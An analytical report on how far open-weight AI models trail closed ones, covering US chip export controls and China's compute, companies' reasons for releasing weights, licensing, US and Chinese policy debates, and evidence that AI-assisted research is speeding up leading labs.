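The first controls limited a chip's arithmetic speed and how quickly it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia easily got around them by making versions for China with slower connections and nearly the same arithmetic speed. The October 2023 rules restricted arithmetic speed much more strictly. The table shows estimates from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* of what China bought legally from Nvidia. An H100 equivalent is the arithmetic capacity of one H100.

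| Period | Best Nvidia chips on legal sale in China | Bought, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 224,000 |

The H20 has only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200 but a lot of memory bandwidth, so it is much better at serving users than at training.

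The US government then blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and announced in December that it would permit sales of the far more powerful H200. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the resulting rule could let up to a million chips into China, about four times what China could make itself in 2026. None had arrived by April 2026. Feith suggests that Beijing may have wanted its companies to rely on Huawei. In August, TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, still considered H200 shipments highly uncertain.

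The main rules in force in December 2026 are:

- Chips up to the level of the H200 can go to China if the US government approves each licence. More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series, remain off limits.
- Companies headquartered in China need a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world. This rule dates from November 2023, but Baker McKenzie, a law firm, explains that companies were unsure whether it still applied until the government confirmed it in May 2026. Feith says that Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had apparently been buying Blackwell servers in the meantime.
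- Since 19 November, exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have needed a licence, unless the customer is American.
- Also since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies.

The H200 licences require exporters to verify that users won't transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed to the US government, according to the law firm Fenwick. Read literally, this condition would stop a developer from publishing those weights.

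### The rule on rented chips

Renting chips had been the largest gap in the controls. A Chinese developer could legally train a model on Nvidia's best chips if they were in someone else's data centre abroad. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency began mapping these rentals after the release of Kimi K3. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export office, said the November rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

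Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant compute as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

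DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, nearly three times the threshold. A cluster just under the threshold would take about five months to train V3, which needed 2.8 million chip-hours, and over a year to train DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which needed about three times as much compute. Labs can still run small experiments on rented chips, but they can't train a competitive flagship model unless the data centre gets a licence.

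Suppliers reacted quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, Garcia Herrero (2026) expects Chinese AI companies to be among the losers.

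Export controls may still have a large loophole. Nanos and colleagues say Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk's estimate, made in spring 2026, adds up four sources. Figures are in thousands of H100 equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026 | 600–1,800 |
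| Chinese-made chips | 904 | 560–1,100 |
| Legal imports | 460 | 395–570 |
| Smuggled chips | 452 | 194–1,345 |
| Total | 2,800 | 1,800–4,800 |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers have produced. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese models need for training and serving, also came to about 2.8 million. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute, roughly five times China's 15%.

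Smuggling is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, and put the likely total at 660,000, somewhat above ChinaTalk's figure. SemiAnalysis estimates a higher total of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, which would be more than a million chips if each drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

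SemiAnalysis bases part of its evidence on a mismatch in trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. This is because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first shipped them, so many servers seem to reach China through other countries. Some are ordinary servers that anyone may legally sell to China, but those passing through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they are AI servers.

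Analysts also disagree about how useful the rented chips are. ChinaTalk thinks delays in sending data to and from China probably rule them out for large training runs. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia. Carnegie's account is more plausible, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the same data centre.

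Chinese chipmakers are growing but remain small by American standards. Chan reports plans for 750,000 of Huawei's latest Ascend chips and 500,000 Cambricon chips in 2026. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's output is equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip. That is about 1 to 2% of the US figure of 6.89 million.

### From a rule to a weaker model

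A new restriction takes a long time to affect the models that developers release:

1. The rule allows a period of grace. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.
2. Developers keep using the chips they own. Nvidia had to stop selling the H800 to China in October 2023, and DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on H800s, 14 months later.
3. New clusters arrive late or turn out smaller than planned. A developer that switches to Huawei's chips also has to adapt its software.
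4. With fewer chips, researchers run fewer experiments and find fewer improvements for the next model.
5. The final training run takes perhaps three months, and testing comes after it.

If a developer loses its rented chips in February 2027, then spends six months on experiments and three on training, its first model built entirely under the new rule would come out at the very end of 2027. Updates that need only post-training could show an effect sooner, perhaps by the summer. A steady lag in early 2027 would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the rule works. This timing also makes distillation defences easier to test, since the new rule is unlikely to explain much of a delay in matching Claude Fable 5.2 next spring.

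The lag formula roughly estimates the eventual effect. The table assumes that all Chinese developers lose the same share of their compute, that effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, and that nothing else changes.

| What Chinese developers lose | Share of their compute | Added lag |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips, if they provide a fifth | 20% | 1 month |
| Rented chips, by ChinaTalk's estimate | 36% | 2 months |
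| Rented and smuggled chips | 52% | 3.5 months |

The first row uses a round figure close to the Institute for Progress's estimate of "over a fifth", quoted in *How will the chip loophole closure affect China's AI development?* (Lim, 2026). A developer that trains mainly on rented chips would lose more than the average.

Chinese developers could also replace some of the compute they lose. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects them to move training to China and serve users from abroad, which would free chips at home. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so a million H200s would make up for nearly all the rented compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. Whether developers get them depends on both the Chinese and US governments.

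### Do the controls widen the gap?

Feith argues that compute will probably decide the AI race, and that Huawei's growing lag behind Nvidia shows export controls are working. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and Feith cites a projection that they could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The Institute for Progress estimates that, with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. With unrestricted H200 sales to China, that advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and the number format used to compare the chips.

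New chips change the overall ratio of US to Chinese compute only gradually. Suppose the United States starts with five times China's compute and triples its stock in a year. If it adds 21 to 49 times as much as China does, its advantage grows to between 10 and 12.5 times. By the lag formula, that adds three to four months to the lag. With unrestricted H200 sales, the advantage would be between about 1.6 and 6 times at the end of the year, so the lag would grow by a month at most and might shrink a lot. The decision on H200s could therefore matter more than the rule on rentals.

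There is little sign so far that the controls have widened the gap. China's share of world compute was about 15% in late 2025 and 14% in ChinaTalk's later estimate, though the two estimates used different methods, and the best open-weight models stayed around four months behind closed ones. The relevant record is short, because Meta's Llama led the open-weight field for part of 2024 and the lag has depended mainly on Chinese developers only since about the end of that year.

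Others think the controls delay China more than they stop it. Chan accepts that they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but expects them to speed up China's chip industry later. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese-made chips had 41% in 2025, and TrendForce expects them to take nearly 90% of the high-end market in 2026. Chan also thinks the chip shortage led to much of Chinese developers' work on efficiency, including DeepSeek's sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and Moonshot's use of 4-bit numbers.

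Market share is weak evidence for this view, because it rises when Nvidia can't sell, even if Chinese factories make no more chips. Output is a better test. Chinese foundries aim to increase production of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one to two years. If they do it in one year, they will match the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute. If it takes two, output will grow only about 2.2 times a year, and China will fall further behind unless each wafer also yields much more computing power. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels and batteries without comparable US controls, so its chip industry might have grown anyway. The efficiency argument has better support, because Chinese developers have kept up with far less compute, but their published methods also help American companies.

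A third view is that the controls leak too much to have a large effect. According to ChinaTalk, smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of China's compute, which would help explain why four years of controls have not produced a longer lag. But if leakage is the explanation, the past lag can't show what strict controls would do. The November rule will be the first real test of strict controls, if the government enforces it and licenses few exceptions.

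The evidence suggests that closing the rental route would have a modest effect, probably adding a month or two to the lag of Chinese models, mostly from late 2027. The effect would be larger if smuggling also fell and H200s stayed out of China. Larger estimates depend on several restrictions holding at once, and these may not last, since US policy on the H20 alone changed twice in four months.

### If the open-weight leaders were American

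Export controls affect the gap between American and Chinese developers. They affect the gap between open and closed models only because Chinese developers now lead in open-weight models. Chip shortages also limit Chinese companies' closed models, including Alibaba's.

American open-weight models therefore limit how much the controls can widen the open–closed gap. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the frontier and Amazon Ergo about six. If every Chinese open-weight model had disappeared that day, the open-weight lag would have grown to about six months, and any further growth would have depended on how well American open-weight developers kept up with the frontier.

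If American companies led open-weight development, tighter controls would have no direct effect on the open–closed lag, because those companies can buy any chip they can afford. The US lead over China could then grow while open models caught up with closed ones. Tighter controls would still hurt American open-weight developers indirectly, because they can learn from the detailed reports that DeepSeek and others publish, and Chinese researchers with fewer chips would have fewer results to share.

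## Who chooses to release weights, and who pays

Chips, data and skill determine how good a model a company can train, but open-weight models improve only if companies publish the weights. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 tomorrow, the lag would fall to zero until a developer released a better closed model. That might not take long, since Anthropic went from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in about ten weeks.

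A decision to stop publishing weights takes longer to affect the gap, because nobody can recall weights that are already public. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all kept their new models closed from December 2026, people could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro. But its lag behind closed models would grow from three months to six by early March 2027, and would keep growing until another developer released a better open-weight model. The closest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 14 points below Kimi on the Progress Index.

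The departure of one company may make no difference. Meta released its first closed flagship in April 2026, yet the lag stayed at about four months through the first half of the year, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out. Meta no longer had the best open-weight model by then. The overall lag is simply the lag of whichever publishing developer is closest to the frontier:

$$L_{\text{open}} = \min(L_1, L_2, \dots, L_n).$$

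Having several such developers makes it more likely that at least one will keep publishing its best models. If three of them each have a 70% chance of still doing so in a year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.3^3$, or 97%. But a funding drought, a new Chinese rule or a serious cyberattack could push all three to stop at once. If they always made the same choice, the chance would be only 70%.

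### Why a company would give a model away

Companies that publish weights usually earn money from something else that people need to use the models. Bryan Catanzaro, who helps lead Nvidia's Nemotron series of open models, gives two reasons for Nvidia's approach in Interconnects' January 2026 interview *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. First, Nvidia trains its own models to learn which number formats and model designs its future chips should support, because its customers run expensive experiments to find this out and keep the results to themselves. Second, Nvidia sells more chips when more people build with AI. Catanzaro calls Nemotron "a business decision" and denies that charity is a motive.

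Amazon has a similar motive, since it rents out computing power and designs its own chips. It sells Ergo through its Bedrock cloud service, where a preview version running on Amazon's new chips produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 for the standard version (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Amazon (2026) says it published the weights because customers want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it to their own data.

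A free model can also win over software developers and limit what rivals charge. Governments also have reasons to encourage releases. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 backed open-weight models and promised start-ups and academics better access to computing power, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*.

The strongest reason against releasing weights is lost revenue, since any hosting company can sell a model whose weights are public. Another is the risk of misuse. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that a day after Amazon released Ergo, versions with the safeguards removed were circulating on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A third reason is that regulators may impose more duties on the most capable models.

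All of these costs rise with capability, but a chip seller gains even if an open model is good but not the best. This would explain why several companies release the weights of their second-best model and keep the best one closed.

### Meta's two changes of course

In a July 2024 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, as Meta had depended on Apple's phones.

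The next generation, Llama 4, disappointed. The technology writer Siegler calls it a disaster and attributes this more to rivals' better use of mixture-of-experts designs than to openness. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with the closed Muse Spark, which led on some health and image benchmarks but fell short in coding and agentic work, according to *Life After Llama*.

eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that Meta returned to open weights four months later. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, and promised the weights of a larger one. Siegler attributes the change partly to the success of Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3's success can't be the whole explanation, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in early April that Meta planned to open versions of its next models while keeping some of the largest closed.

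Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, describes the strategy as a way to distribute Meta's AI on hardware that Meta doesn't control. The larger model fits this description because, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two Apple desktop computers can run all 816 billion parameters. Meta published those weights on 15 October, about ten weeks after launching Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model.

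By then Meta also had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson adds that the European AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risks. The exemption probably helps Glimmer more than Muse Spark Open, whose licence limits commercial use.

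Meta's return did little to reduce the overall lag. In Amazon's tests, Muse Spark Open solved 5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 63%. Amazon competes with both models' developers, but a biased set-up is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Muse Spark Open was the best American open-weight model for only three weeks, until Thinking Machines, a start-up, released Inkling 2 Small on 5 November.

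### Alibaba, OpenAI and Moonshot

Alibaba built its reputation on open Qwen models but kept its most powerful new ones closed in spring 2026, as Axios reported. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b under a permissive licence in August 2025, but launched GPT-5, a much stronger closed model, in the same week. A frontier developer can therefore release weights without narrowing the gap.

Moonshot publishes its best models, but it has begun to sell access to them before releasing the weights. In an October podcast, Brand said it was increasingly common for developers to hold back weights for a few weeks in this way. Moonshot waited twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which accounted for almost a fifth of the model's 64-day lag on release. A three-month wait would have raised that lag to nearly five months. By waiting longer, Moonshot could earn more from each model and still release the weights,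 but the lag would grow even if its models were as good as before.

### Nvidia without Huang, for eleven days

Nvidia has more than 500 technical staff on Nemotron and publishes training data and methods along with the weights. Other developers can use the data and methods even if they don't need the model. The models are still far behind. In Amazon's tests on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 3.7% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9%.

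The programme also seemed to depend heavily on Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder. On 12 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* that he had resigned as chief executive. Two days later, Lambert wrote that Huang's funding for open models would "very likely dry up", and that the field had lost the one person powerful enough to defend it in a political crisis.

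Nvidia's board ruled out Huang's return on 17 November, but voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*. The board said that, after input from senior levels of the US government, it was confident his return posed no national security risk. Its inquiry, which began after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, is still under way. Nvidia has since announced Nemotron 4 Super for the first quarter of 2027, so the immediate danger to the programme seems to have passed.

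More money might not have produced a leading American open model. Lambert quotes Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, who thinks talent is what's scarce, because most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Patel thinks Moonshot's team is probably as good as those at the American labs and better than Thinking Machines'. On this view, a rich sponsor can fund a continued supply of open-weight models but can't easily bring them near the frontier by spending more.

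Ergo is some evidence against Patel. Amazon had closed its AGI lab and laid off staff in July, and few people expected a competitive model from it. Yet Ergo, an American open-weight model, came within about six months of the frontier. *Podcast #21* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts the usual American lag at eight to nine months. On a private set of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo scored 65.4%, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 58.6% but well behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 85.3%. Amazon chose the tasks, so the lead over Kimi needs independent confirmation.

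### From free licences to revenue sharing

A licence determines who may earn money from published weights. Brand recalls that developers switched to very permissive licences after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Many of those developers are now adopting licences that require larger companies to pay, a change Brand calls "two steps backwards". The table shows how the terms vary.

| Model | Weights released | Terms | What the developer sells |
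|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Permissive (Apache 2.0) | Stronger closed models |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Permissive (Apache 2.0) | Mostly advertising |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Free for many developers, with commercial limits | Mostly advertising |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Weights follow after twelve days of exclusive access | Access to its models |
| Ergo | December 2026 | Large hosting companies need a contract | Cloud computing |

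Ergo's licence lets anyone use the model commercially, modify it and build it into a product. A company that sells access to Ergo itself must sign a separate contract with Amazon if it had more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. KIberblick explains that the limit applies to the revenue of the whole company and its affiliates, not just its revenue from Ergo, so a large firm with a small hosting business needs a contract too. The licence has no rule on whether others may train models on Ergo's answers.

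Many companies normally host an open-weight model and compete on price. AI Founders' *Amazon's Ergo Is Free to Download* (2026) points out that Amazon, which sells Ergo on Bedrock, can now control that competition. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Ergo's licence doesn't directly affect the capability lag, because anyone can still download the weights, but it could affect how much money is available for the next model.

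Lambert calls it a crucial question whether revenue sharing raises much money, and says the developers haven't revealed the answer. If hosting companies paid the developer a fifth of their sales, an illustrative share, they would need to sell $5 billion of access to a model for the developer to recover the $1 billion that a frontier training run may now cost. That is about three times Z.ai's annualised revenue in August. But DeepSeek's V4-Pro needed only about three times as much compute as V3, or some $17 million at V3's rental price. At the same share, hosts could cover that with sales of about $84 million. Revenue sharing might therefore pay for a follower's final training runs, though not for its experiments and salaries, and it looks far too small to finance a challenge for the lead.

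Brand doubts that the fees matter to a company as large as Amazon, given the legal work they require. They could matter more to a start-up. Thinking Machines, which still uses a permissive licence, was reportedly about to raise money at a $40 billion valuation in November. Lambert didn't expect the money to keep it near the best closed models for long.

Chips are now so scarce that hosts compete little on price and earn good margins on open-weight models, according to Lambert. When the shortage eases, prices and margins should fall, and a developer that takes a share of hosts' sales would earn less. Companies that run the model for themselves, including some of the heaviest potential users, pay the developer nothing in either case.

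### The American debate over restrictions

Governments can override these decisions. In July 2024 the Biden White House saw no need yet to restrict open weights, as Fortune (2024) reported. The debate became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Forecasters expected an open-weight model to match it within a year.

President Trump signed an order in early June that set up a voluntary review of new models before release but didn't compel companies to share information, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). By mid-July a White House official was not ruling out further action on Chinese open models, as Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, thought the most likely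 step was a ban or indefinite delay for any open-weight model clearly stronger than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2.

The case for restrictions is that a developer can't undo a release or control what users do afterwards. In April, Anthropic warned that capabilities like Mythos's would soon spread to people not committed to using them safely, and that the consequences could be severe. Critics also complain that Chinese developers built their models partly by distilling American ones.

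More than 200 companies and organisations replied in a letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories, who include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, admit that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix faults in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want targeted legal remedies for unlawful extraction and no broad limits on distillation. Anthropic did not sign. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or software that become more valuable when models are cheap.

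Lambert, whose company Interconnects AI also signed, adds that an American ban wouldn't stop criminals from downloading a model that remained legal in China, and would mainly hurt American firms that build on open weights. Lambert accuses Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", since it would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors disappeared. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, but that doesn't show that the security concern is wrong.

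Events since then have given each side some support. In October, Lambert judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had reached the cyber ability of the original Mythos, and that there was little public evidence of new harm more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. However, Epoch AI used the same model to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert became less confident after a wave of serious software flaws that month, and said in December that one attack with a Chinese open-weight model could lead to a ban.

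### What the government decided

The White House presented its review process to the industry on 4 August. The process applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they were considering extending it to open weights. The government did not publish the details. Tech Brew suggests that the exemption for open models may reflect a wish for more American ones.

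Washington is dealing with Chinese models separately. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists measures officials had considered, such as making American hosts liable for security breaches caused by Chinese models, or putting the developers on a trade blacklist. In August, Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models and asked the government to remove obstacles for American ones instead, according to Fortune (2026). By 21 October, federal agencies could no longer use DeepSeek, TechCentral.ie reported. DeepSeek loses some customers as a result, but everyone else can still use its weights.

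The options would affect the gap very differently. The table starts from early December, when the best Chinese open-weight model was three months behind closed models and the best American one was six months behind, and assumes that nothing else changes.

| Policy | Lag worldwide | Lag for law-abiding American users |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 3 months | 3 months |
| US ban on Chinese open-weight models | 3 months | 6 months |
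| Review that delays only closed models, by one month | 2 months | 2 months |
| Worldwide rule that open weights wait six months after an equal closed model | At least 6 months | At least 6 months |
| Worldwide ban above a fixed level of capability | Grows by a month every month | Grows by a month every month |

An American ban would therefore widen the gap for American buyers but do little to protect networks from foreign attackers. It could still slow Chinese developers later by reducing their income. A fixed ceiling would have the largest effect, but only if other countries enforced it too. Lambert thinks only a global agreement could limit open-weight progress, and that governments are nowhere near reaching one.

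### Controls in China

China could restrict the leading open-weight models more effectively than the United States, because it can act before their developers publish them. Interconnects (2026) reported in October that both countries had new regulatory controls, and said the open-model ecosystem was moving towards regulatory uncertainty. Lambert had written in July that China is very sensitive to risk, and that Z.ai has its own reasons to be careful as a listed company.

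Chinese leaders also have reasons to keep allowing open releases. Open models spread cheaply through the country's factories and logistics networks, and they win users abroad for companies that can't match American spending. If Beijing did stop Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek from publishing their best models, all three would close at once, so having several open developers would offer no protection. Open models' lag behind closed ones would then gradually approach that of the best American open-weight model, and its size would depend on whether Amazon, Meta and Nvidia still thought strong models were worth giving away.

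## Whether AI-assisted research lets closed developers pull away

AI models now do part of the work of building new ones, which could let closed developers pull away even if others keep publishing their best weights. The developer with the best model and the most compute can run many copies of it as research assistants, find improvements sooner, and use those improvements to build a better assistant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the end point recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point, but that delegating work to AI is already speeding up its research.

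### How a faster leader changes the lag

Suppose an open-weight developer starts four months behind. The leader then speeds up to $a$ times the old pace, and the follower to $f$ times. After $t$ months the follower has made $ft$ months' worth of progress at the old pace. The leader passed that level $(ft-4)/a$ months after the speed-up began, so the lag is

$$L(t) = t - \frac{ft-4}{a} = \left(1-\frac{f}{a}\right)t + \frac{4}{a}.$$

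This holds once the follower has passed the leader's starting level. The table shows the result when the leader doubles its pace. The score gap starts at 4.7 points, assuming the leader's old pace was 14 ECI points a year.

| Follower's pace | Lag after one year | Lag after two years | Score gap after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 months | 14 months | 19 points |
| 1.5 times the old pace | 5 months | 8 months | 12 points |
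| Twice the old pace | 2 months | 2 months | 5 points |

A follower that keeps the old pace spends the first four months reaching levels that the leader reached before speeding up, so its lag stays at four months. After that, the lag grows by half a month every month.

If AI-assisted research compounds, each better model raises the pace again. That widens the score gap quickly but doesn't necessarily lengthen the lag. If a developer's pace depends only on how good its current model is, a follower four months behind goes through the same acceleration and stays four months behind. If the pace doubled every year, the score gap would too. The lag grows only if the leader has something that followers still lack when they reach the same level, such as more compute for experiments.

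### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

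Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

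Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration may also be limited to tasks that software can grade, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. The lower figure may be more relevant to the open–closed gap, which depends on the best closed model from any company. If $a = 1.4$ and the follower's pace doesn't change, a four-month lag would grow to just over six months in a year.

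Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. When researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to give them more compute for testing ideas, and Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. That would make the acceleration harder for followers to copy, since they can obtain capable research agents more easily than chips.

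### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI than about how much faster its models improve as a result. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday by mid-August. In a second report under the same title, published in November, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take an unaided person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March.

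In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks involving inference code, the software that runs finished models. In the six months to July, humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents also did very little high-level planning.

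OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its researchers also had much more compute than in 2025, so agents may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures of activity.

### Little sign of it in the lag so far

Released models provide some evidence that progress has sped up. In November, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI score of 174, which was above the earlier trend and five points above the previous record. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes about four months. But this is only one score, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it by 17 November, so neither company had a clear lead.

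Open-weight models have not fallen as far behind as the simple argument implies. If the leaders had doubled their pace in October 2025 and followers had not sped up, a four-month lag would have grown to nine months by December 2026. If the leaders had instead sped up by a factor of 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, the lag would have grown to almost seven months. Raschka measured a lag of three months. That figure comes from a different index, but the gap is large enough to suggest that followers have sped up too, or that much of the leaders' acceleration has not reached released models.

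Reasoning models apparently sped up progress on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, and followers still kept up. But AI-assisted research may be harder for them to copy, because it requires a continuing supply of compute as well as a method.

### Limits on a runaway lead

AI can multiply research labour much faster than it multiplies progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. Capability depends on both training compute and software, so doubling overall progress through software alone requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If both matter equally,

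$$\text{software progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}},$$

and with compute fixed, labour must rise four- to ninefold. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the boost to labour must now be about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. By the same formula, a follower whose agents gave it only half the leader's boost would still improve its software 71% as fast, if the two had equal experiment compute.

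Leading developers and their followers don't have equal compute, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate whether labour can replace research compute. One of their two models suggests that it can, and the other that it can't. If labour can't replace compute, a shortage of chips will limit followers sooner than leaders.

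*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counts an acceleration as self-sustaining only if AI can speed up progress without any growth in human labour or compute from outside. Even full automation of research may not be enough to meet that test. But the paper also allows for an economic loop, in which better models earn money that pays for more compute and data. This loop favours closed developers because they keep more of the revenue from their models.

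Uneven abilities are another limit. If AI makes a share $p$ of research work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

This is Amdahl's law, from computer design. When $p$ is one half, even instantaneous agents only double the pace, and agents that work five times as fast as people multiply it by 1.67. A follower with those much weaker agents would still be four months behind after one year and six months behind after two.

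In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert uses the same law to argue against a runaway lead. Agents are good at improving one measure at a time, but a leading model has to improve on many at once. Similar agents also tend to propose similar ideas, and few people could think of 300 to 400 useful tasks a day to give them. People will also still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute. Lambert therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential, with AI greatly speeding up work on known methods but not producing the next paradigm.

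If Lambert is right, AI-assisted research could even narrow the gap, because followers would copy each breakthrough faster while new breakthroughs would arrive no more often.

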